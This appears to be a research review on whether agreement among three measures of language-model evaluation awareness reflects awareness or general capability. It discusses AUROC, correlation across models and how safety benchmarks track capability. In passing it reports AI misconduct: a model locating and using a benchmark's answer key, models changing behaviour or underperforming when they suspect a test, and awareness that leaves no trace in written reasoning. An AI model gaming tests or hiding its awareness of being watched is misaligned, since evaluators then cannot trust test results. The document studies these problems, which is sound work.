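# Does agreement among evaluation-awareness measures across language models reflect awareness or general capability?

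## Three measures of evaluation awareness and what their agreement could mean

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. Developers and outside evaluators test a model before release and use the results to predict how it will behave afterward. The prediction holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and models increasingly tell the two apart. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, lists this trend among the main developments of the preceding year and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result.

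Evaluation awareness can distort test results in several ways. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic published in March 2026, in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that its questions came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would be unreliable.

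Researchers cannot directly measure whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated, so they infer it from indicators. Three are in common use: what the model does, what it answers when asked, and what it writes unprompted in its reasoning. If models that score high on one indicator also score high on the others, all three may be measuring the same thing, but that depends on what produces the scores.

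### One prompt scored three ways

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to read a partner's text messages without the partner knowing. A researcher writes the request in two versions. One looks like a test, with the header "Privacy, item 14 of 200" and the stiff grammar of a questionnaire. The other looks like an ordinary message, in lower case and with a typing error. (The scores that follow are invented.)

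The behavioural indicator is the change in what the model does between the two versions. If the model refuses in 16 of 20 runs on the test-like version and in 11 of 20 on the real-looking one, it scores 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Vishwarupe and colleagues formally define this difference as the expected score for some behaviour in test-like contexts minus the expected score in contexts that resemble ordinary use. They also require the grader to apply the same standard in both, because a change in grading would otherwise look like a change in the model. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, use nearly the same quantity but ignore its sign. One small open model in their study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, flatly refused 16.5% of the time on 2,587 prompts that presented a task as real, and 10.7% of the time on matched prompts that presented it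 as hypothetical.

Such a difference shows that the wording mattered, but not why. Calling a request "hypothetical" could raise compliance because the harm is imaginary, rather than because the model detects a test. The measured effect also depends on which wording is the baseline. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% in the original wording, 13.2% with a notice that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with an assurance that the situation was real. The grading notice therefore lowered compliance by almost five percentage points relative to the original wording, but raised it by one point relative to the "real" version.

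A model that recognises an evaluation may not change its behaviour in the way a researcher expects. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that follows models from chat to the control of robots, describes an episode in which the model identified the environment as a simulated evaluation in its reasoning and considered that refusal might be the correct response. It then guessed that it was expected to do the task, and carried on as instructed.

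The self-report indicator is the model's answer when someone asks whether an interaction is a test. After the exchange about the text messages, the researcher adds a question such as "Was the above conversation an evaluation?" and tries it in several wordings. If the model answers "yes" to four out of five, it scores 0.8. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) use this method in *EvalDetectBench*. Of their 20 closed questions, 17 are more or less direct and three are indirect, such as whether the phrasing seems spontaneous. For each model, they choose the set of up to five questions that best reveals its ability to tell tests from real use, and they average the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

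"Self-report" is a loose name, because the model often judges a transcript that another model produced. Nayan and colleagues call the same procedure behavioural detection, although it does not measure how the model behaves during the task. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unasked. This reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly, and they acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested that assumption.

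The reasoning-trace indicator is a model's unprompted statement, in its written reasoning, that it may be under test. Many papers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. If 3 of 20 traces on the test-like version contain a remark like "this looks like a privacy benchmark", the score is 0.15. A second model usually reads the traces. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the outputs of six open models on a scale from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for strategic adaptation to the test. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of the outputs scored 0.

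A zero or low score on this indicator is hard to interpret because it may reflect how much reasoning a developer chooses to reveal. On hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, *SayDo* reports suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of closed-loop ones, where the model acts and sees the results. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no sign of suspicion, but the researchers had only summaries of its reasoning. The GPT models returned reasoning too rarely for a firm judgement.

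The same model has now scored 0.25, 0.8 and 0.15 on the same request. These scores cannot be meaningfully compared with one another, since a difference in refusals and a share of "yes" answers are in different units. Researchers can instead check whether the models that score high on one measure also score high on another.

### Rates and discrimination

To rank models, we need to combine each model's scores on many items (an item is one prompt or transcript) into a single score. The simplest is how often the model says "test". The alternative is to measure how well its answers separate tests from real use, usually with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test item gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When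 the answers are yes or no, the AUROC equals ½ + (h − f)/2, where h is the share of test items that the model labels "test" and f is the share of real items that it labels "test".

Ranking models by how often they label items as tests can give the opposite order to ranking them by AUROC. Suppose model A labels 95% of test items and 90% of real ones as tests, while model B labels 60% and 10%. Model A has a much higher rate, but its AUROC is 0.525, barely above chance, while model B's is 0.75. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests frontier models on biological research prompts, found a similar pattern in refusals. The model best at separating the benchmark's tiers of prompts ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

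Rates can also make an indicator look more informative about a single item than it is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied several measures of awareness to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as evaluations, against 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real traffic, so such remarks were up to 1,500 times as common in tests. By the formula above, the AUROC is about 0.97 for the direct question and between 0.51 and 0.63 for the reasoning trace. The reasoning trace scores lower because most test samples contain no remark about testing, although such a remark is strong evidence of a test when it occurs.

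Discrimination is also preferable for the self-report indicator because a question that mentions evaluation may itself push a model towards answering "evaluation". If the push is equally strong on test items and real ones, their ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Li and colleagues chose the measure for this reason, but they concede that the defence is partial because the push may be stronger on ambiguous real conversations than on obvious tests.

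Much of the self-report work draws on a dataset from the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues. Li and colleagues report that the dataset holds 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. Nayan and colleagues ran 37 open models on 500 of the dataset's chat transcripts. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819 that Needham and colleagues reported.

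Studies often score one indicator of evaluation awareness as a rate and another as accuracy at telling tests from real use, which makes the two hard to compare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this with two Anthropic models. With reasoning switched on, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, against 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models were asked to tell test transcripts from real ones, Opus was slightly better, by two to three percentage points in some settings. The order of the models may have reversed because the second measure relied on direct questions rather than volunteered remarks, or because it was an accuracy rather than a rate.

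### From a table of scores to a correlation

A full comparison has three dimensions: models, items and indicators. The invented table below shows two of the indicators for three models on four items. A behavioural row for each model would complete it.

| Model | Indicator | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-report | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
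| A | Reasoning trace | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B | Self-report | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | Reasoning trace | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | Self-report | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | Reasoning trace | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Averaging over the items gives one number for each model and indicator, as does computing an AUROC instead. Researchers usually measure agreement between two indicators by the correlation of their scores across models, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. It ranges from −1, when one score falls as an exact linear function of the other, to 1, when it rises as one. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw scores.

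In the table, the models average 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on one indicator and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the other, so the correlation across models, or model-level agreement, is 1. Within each model, the prompts that draw more "yes" answers draw fewer spontaneous remarks, so in this deliberately extreme example the item-level agreement is −1. Averaging keeps the differences between models but discards which prompts produced them, so two indicators can correlate highly across models even if they respond to quite different prompts.

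Psychologists have long asked what a correlation between two tests proves. Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same property correlate strongly, and discriminant validity requires that measures of different properties correlate less. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined these requirements in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of the correlations researchers get when they measure each of several traits by each of several methods.

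Evaluation awareness is one trait, so it fills only part of such a matrix. A researcher could add a second trait, such as a model's recognition that the user is a child, and measure it with the same three methods, by asking the model, comparing its behavior with and without signs of a young user, and searching its reasoning for unprompted remarks about age. Two traits measured by three methods give six measures and 15 correlations.

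| Pairs of measures | Number | What a high correlation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 6 | The measures converge on the trait |
| Different traits, same method | 3 | The method itself moves the scores |
| Different traits, different methods | 6 | Something broad, such as general capability, moves everything |

The six same-trait correlations mean little unless they are clearly higher than the other nine. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models and found that many benchmarks fail it. Model rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as rankings on tests of the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a subject. The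 accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. None of these benchmarks measures evaluation awareness, but indicators of evaluation awareness could fail in the same ways, and a study that correlates them only with one another cannot detect these failures.

### Three explanations of agreement

If the measures correlate across models, one explanation is that models differ in how readily they recognise a test, and that this recognition affects their behaviour, answers and reasoning. The correlation should then persist among models of equal general capability, the broad ability that makes some models better than others on most tasks.

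General capability could also produce the correlation by itself. A stronger model may be better at classifying transcripts, as it is at classifying most things. It may also comment on more features of a prompt in its reasoning and adjust its refusals more finely to the wording. These could be separate skills that improve together. The correlation between two measures would then depend on how closely each follows capability, and it would fade among equally capable models.

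The remaining possible explanation for agreement is shared method effects. If one grader model reads both the answers and the reasoning, and finds more signs of awareness in longer texts, then models that write at length will score high on both measures. Method effects can also hide agreement, for example when a developer withholds the reasoning of a model that does recognise tests.

These explanations can all be true at once. Capability may be what lets a model recognise tests, in which case the indicators measure the same construct and capability causes it. Removing all variation associated with capability would then also remove some genuine awareness. Stronger models may also reason at greater length, which makes it hard to separate the effects of capability from those of the measurement method. Estimating how much of the agreement each explanation accounts for would require applying all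 three indicators to the same models and prompts, with controls for capability and output length. No published study appears to have done this. Williams and colleagues applied three measures side by side, but they did not include the behavioural indicator, and they tested only one model, so their results cannot yield a correlation across models.

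## How general capability can produce agreement across models

If two indicators have nothing in common except that both rise with general capability, a short calculation gives the correlation between them across models.

### Two indicators with one cause

Let G be a model's general capability, A its score on the self-report indicator and B its score on the reasoning-trace indicator. Standardize all three across models, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that each score is partly capability and partly something else:

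A = aG + u, and B = bG + v

The loadings a and b are the correlations of the two indicators with capability. The remainders u and v contain whatever else affects the scores, such as chance or the wording of the questions. If the indicators share only capability, the remainders are unrelated to capability and to each other.

The correlation between two standardized scores is the average of their product. Here the product is abG² + aGv + bGu + uv. The terms containing u or v average to zero, and G² averages 1 because G has variance 1. The correlation between the indicators is therefore ab.

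If the two indicators have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on general capability, their correlation is 0.56. A researcher who saw only that correlation might conclude that both indicators measure evaluation awareness, although the equations include no term for it. The indicators would not correlate among models of equal capability.

General capability can also produce agreement among all three measures when the behavioural indicator is added. If that indicator's loading on general capability is 0.5, it correlates at 0.40 with self-report and at 0.35 with the reasoning trace. A researcher can recover the loadings from these two correlations and the 0.56 correlation between self-report and the reasoning trace. For self-report, the loading is the square root of 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is 0.8. But the calculation would be the same if the common cause were a model's ability to recognise tests, so the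 researcher needs a separate measure of capability to tell which cause explains the agreement.

Capability and a shared construct can also both contribute to the correlation. If the construct is unrelated to capability and the indicators load on it at s and t, their correlation is ab + st, where ab is capability's contribution. An observed 0.56 might combine 0.20 from capability (loadings of 0.4 and 0.5) with 0.36 from the construct. Partial correlation, the usual adjustment for capability, is meant to isolate the construct's contribution. Capability can also hide agreement. If one indicator loads on capability at −0.5 and the other at 0.7, capability contributes −0.35, which almost cancels the 0.36 from the construct.

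### The general factor in benchmark scores

This argument treats capability as a single number, which is a strong simplification for systems that write code, translate and answer medical questions. The evidence for doing so comes from methods psychologists developed to study human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain the pattern.

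Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical human samples. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with usually 40% to 50% in humans. The average loading on this factor was 0.81, so by the formula above, the general factor alone would produce a correlation of about 0.66 between a typical pair of tests. A smaller factor, common to the knowledge and reading tests, probably accounts for most of the remaining correlation.

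One early analysis found several factors rather than one dominant factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models.

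Three analyses support a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores mainly from developers' own reports.

| Analysis | Models with complete scores | Benchmarks | Variance in the first factor or component |
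|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Zhu and Krakauer report the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The other two figures come from factor analysis, which first excludes the variance specific to each benchmark. All four analyses still imply that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on most others well.

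The size of the general factor depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single collection, MMLU, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a more varied set that included computer use and vision. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained only about half the variance. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on a weaker second component. Scores on that component rose with performance on agentic tasks and fell with performance on vision and some advanced mathematics.

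The number of independent models is also smaller than the total. Zhu began with 421 configurations that passed the coverage rule, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some of these were the same model at different reasoning settings. Ilić and Gignac cut an initial 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove near-copies. Zhu also took data from the same leaderboard as Haznitrama and colleagues, so their results are not independent confirmations.

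Progress over time accounts for another part of the pattern. Recent models do much better than early ones on nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between almost any two benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the linear trend in each benchmark, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, and the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain because the sample has so few models, and the 95% interval includes zero.

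Model size can produce agreement in much the same way as release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a mean rank correlation of 0.64 across 19 reasoning and language tasks for 4,395 models. The correlation fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such analyses largely reflects size. This is still a problem for the study of evaluation awareness, because two indicators that both rise with size will correlate across models whether or not "capability" is the right name for the cause.

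A single factor also does not require a single underlying ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. A developer that improves many abilities at once could likewise produce models that classify transcripts well and comment on their prompts at length, even if the two skills have separate origins.

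### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

The same problem has already arisen with safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure something other than capability, as they are supposed to. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

Their procedure begins with a matrix of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardized each column so that no benchmark would dominate merely because its scores were more spread out.

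Next they extracted the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. Each model's capability composite is the sum of its standardized scores, weighted by that component. They then scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed Spearman's correlation between the safety scores and the composite.

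About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. A selection shows how widely the results varied:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
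| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with the composite than capability benchmarks typically did with one another. The common-cause formula predicts a correlation of roughly 0.67 between ETHICS and TruthfulQA even if moral knowledge and truthfulness have nothing in common besides general capability. For ETHICS and sycophancy it predicts about −0.55, which a reader could mistake for a conflict between knowing what is right and disagreeing with users.

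Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with training compute instead of the composite, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. The correlations were similar, at 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. Because compute is not a test score, overlap in content between the safety and capability benchmarks cannot explain these correlations.

They also found that how closely a measure follows capability can depend on the scoring formula. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.955 when measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the model's probabilities, but at 0.20 when measured with root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score contains a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a model can improve its score by knowing more as well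 as by judging its confidence correctly. Rates and AUROCs of evaluation awareness could likewise differ in how closely they follow capability.

Scores on benchmarks that test knowledge of ethics rose with capability, but scores on those that test conduct did not. This suggests that the self-report indicator, which requires a model to classify a transcript correctly, should load more heavily on capability than the behavioural indicator, which measures a tendency to act differently. If the behavioural indicator's loading were only 0.1, capability could contribute at most 0.1 to its correlation with any other indicator. However, Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measurement, because their results often contradicted plausible arguments about which benchmarks would be independent of capability.

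The 2024 figures come from models far weaker than current ones, but later work has mostly supported the contrast between knowledge and conduct. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But that rating is an imperfect measure of capability. Ren and colleagues treated an earlier version as an alignment benchmark and found a correlation of 0.62 with their composite.

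Results for conduct can also change with the sample of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, the correlation between capability and one kind of safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 to 40 models.

Even when tests are designed to isolate narrow abilities, their average score can correlate with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests of abstract reasoning, spatial working memory and cognitive flexibility. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. One component, a visual version of the abstract reasoning test, correlated at only 0.09.

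### Why the range of models matters

An indicator's loading also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose the two indicators from the first example respond to capability as before and their remainders keep the same size, but the standard deviation of capability in the sample is multiplied by k. The loading a then becomes ak / √(a²k² + 1 − a²), and b changes by the same rule.

| Spread of capability in the sample | Loading of A | Loading of B | Correlation of A and B |
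|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the original | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Half the original | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| A quarter of the original | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The indicators work the same way in every row. Adding some very weak and very strong models is enough to raise the correlation from 0.56 to 0.83, and restricting the sample to models of similar capability nearly eliminates it.

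Suppose instead that the remainders u and v correlate at 0.6 because both contain some recognition of tests that is unrelated to capability. The indicators then correlate at 0.82 in the original sample and still at 0.63 when the spread of capability is a quarter as wide. Agreement among models of similar capability is therefore much better evidence of a shared construct than agreement across a wide range of capability.

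Using ranks instead of raw scores does not remove the problem. Suppose five strong models all beat five weak ones on both indicators, but the order within each group is random. Spearman's correlation will average 0.76, even though the indicators agree only on which group each model belongs to.

The chat models in *Safetywashing* had composite capability scores ranging from −7.56 (Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat) to 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B). Three others (Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B) scored between 0.54 and 1.10. A safety benchmark could correlate strongly with capability across the whole set and still rank those three in any order.

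Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* describes the same effect in its data, where the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. One of its measures, the length of task that a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from the others.

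Researchers studying evaluation awareness face the same choice of sample. Pooling the 37 open models that Nayan and colleagues tested with the nine frontier models of Needham and colleagues would give a larger sample, but it would also widen the gap between the weakest and strongest models, which would raise the correlation between any indicators that follow capability. Restricting a study to frontier models avoids this but makes the estimate less precise. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.88, which is compatible with both no agreement and very strong agreement.

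## How closely each indicator follows capability

General capability can explain agreement among all three indicators only if each one rises with capability. If one indicator's loading on capability is near zero, capability contributes almost nothing to that indicator's correlations with the other two. Studies of evaluation awareness rarely report loadings on a capability composite. Most compare models by size, release date or stage of training, which are imperfect substitutes because a small new model may outperform a large old one.

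### Self-report

*EvalDetectBench* offers the most direct evidence for frontier models. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The evaluations covered 29 benchmarks, from short knowledge questions to software engineering. Many of the real transcripts were coding sessions or chats that users had made public.

| Developer | Model | Released | AUROC |
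|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.87 |
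| Four others | DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5.1 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

Every model scored well above chance, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. If scores were unrelated to release date, the newest model would score highest in all three families about one time in 18 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2), or one time in nine if either of the February 2026 Claude models counts as the newest. Across the eight closed models, the rank correlation between release date and AUROC is about 0.75, but with so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.95.

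The four open models are as recent as the best closed ones but score no higher than 0.81. They were probably less capable than closed models released in the same months. If so, capability explains the scores better than release date does. Claude Haiku 4.5 is both older and smaller than the other two Claude models, so the 0.13 increase from Haiku to Opus could reflect age, size or both.

Accuracy at spotting tests is a measure of capability, so some link with general capability is almost inevitable. A model that follows long texts better, or knows more published benchmarks, should spot tests more accurately even if it is no more likely to suspect a test while working.

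The score also depends on what a model counts as an evaluation. One transcript contains a request for a spreadsheet that projects profits and a statement that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classed the transcript as practical work, on the grounds that real workflows also include review criteria. GPT-5.4 is newer than the other two but has a lower AUROC, and such disagreements may explain part of the gap.

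Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, after testing all 21,699 permitted combinations on a fifth of the transcripts. No question was selected for all six of the closed models they studied in most detail. A question about who mainly benefits from the interaction was selected for five of them, but it performed at chance for GPT-5.4. For some models, a fixed set that earlier researchers had chosen with GPT-4.1 in mind gave AUROCs up to 0.08 lower than the model-specific sets. AUROC varies by only 0.13 across the 12 models, so asking every model the same questions could create or hide a trend with capability.

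Scores also depend on which model wrote the assistant's side of the real transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models continue real coding conversations, then had each model judge the transcripts from all six. Every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, and the judge's identity explained 27.08%. Ideally the writer would explain none of it, since all the conversations came from real use. When the researchers removed the original responses and kept only the users' requests, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that it came from writing style rather than subject matter.

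The ranking of models can depend on which models wrote the transcripts they judge. The ranking from a mixed pool of writers had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ranking that Li and colleagues obtained when each judge saw real transcripts only from its own family. A statistical correction raised the correlation to 0.89. The upward trend within families is large enough to hold despite errors of this size, but a gap of 0.02 between two models is weak evidence of which ranks higher.

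The trend is much weaker among older and smaller models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) asked 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to label 400 prompts, half of them from evaluations. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the models with up to 3 billion parameters labeled 47.5% to 56% of the prompts correctly, and the three larger ones 58.8% to 61.5%. In the Gemma 2 family, accuracy fell from 77.0% at 2 billion parameters to 61.0% at 9 billion and 50.7% at 27 billion. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy is only about 0.24.

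Manek used a single wording and warns that another might have given different results. Li and colleagues found questions that worked for one frontier model and failed for another, so the fall in Gemma 2 may be partly due to Manek's wording. Self-report may also start to follow capability only once models are strong enough to do the task at all.

### Reasoning traces

Published rates of spontaneous remarks about testing vary so much between tests that figures from separate reports cannot be compared. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% in earlier models. Li and colleagues, citing the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), report a rise from 20% to 80% during training. Souly and colleagues found a rate of 36.3% in their tests.

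Comparisons within a single study are safer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran 15 open models on 5,100 prompts to test whether a model's reasoning mentions tailoring an answer to the user's views. They flagged remarks about evaluation mainly to exclude those traces. The table shows their highest rates, from prompts where the user's message stated the preference outright, beside the rates for the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested on prompts from an honesty benchmark.

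| Study | Model | Parameters (billions) | Traces or outputs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | 1,040 | 14.1% |
| Gema and colleagues | Inkling | 975 | 12.6% |
| Gema and colleagues | Qwen 3.5-9B | 9 | 5.6% |
| Gema and colleagues | Qwen 3.5-27B | 27 | 5.5% |
| Gema and colleagues | 11 other models | 4 to 1,600 | Below 5% in every condition |
| Heidari and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B | 32 | 6.1% |
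| Heidari and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 | 5.4% |
| Heidari and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 32 | 5.3% |
| Heidari and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 7 | 3.2% |
| Heidari and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 1.3% |
| Heidari and colleagues | Nemotron 49B | 49 | 0.2% |

The two highest rates in the 15-model study belong to very large models, as expected if the rates reflect capability. But the largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.2 both stayed below 5%, while a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters exceeded 5%. In the smaller study, the largest model had the lowest rate. Quadrupling the size of Qwen3 barely changed its rate, whereas the larger OLMo 3 had about twice the rate of the smaller one.

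A model's developer may matter more than its size. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper, surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. Most made almost no remarks about testing, and the most evaluation-aware was Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of the model that leads the table above. Two generations of one developer's models therefore stand out on two unrelated sets of prompts, which suggests that the tendency comes from training. The remarks disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed the system prompt's instructions to reflect.

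A low rate in a very strong model is also ambiguous. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed evaluation-aware behaviour with no trace of it in the written reasoning. If the most capable models increasingly recognise tests without saying so, this indicator could rise with capability among weaker models and fall among the strongest, and a single loading would not describe either group.

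### The same model at different stages of training

Researchers can hold size fixed by following one model through its training. The OLMo 3 family is suitable because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes intermediate versions. Pretraining on text produces the base model, and three further stages follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a check by a program or another model.

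Heidari and colleagues scored 3,000 outputs from each version, three for each of 1,000 prompts. The figures are the shares of those outputs that showed any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Version | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the smaller model's rate about sevenfold without adding parameters. At the same stage, the two model sizes differed by at most about twofold.

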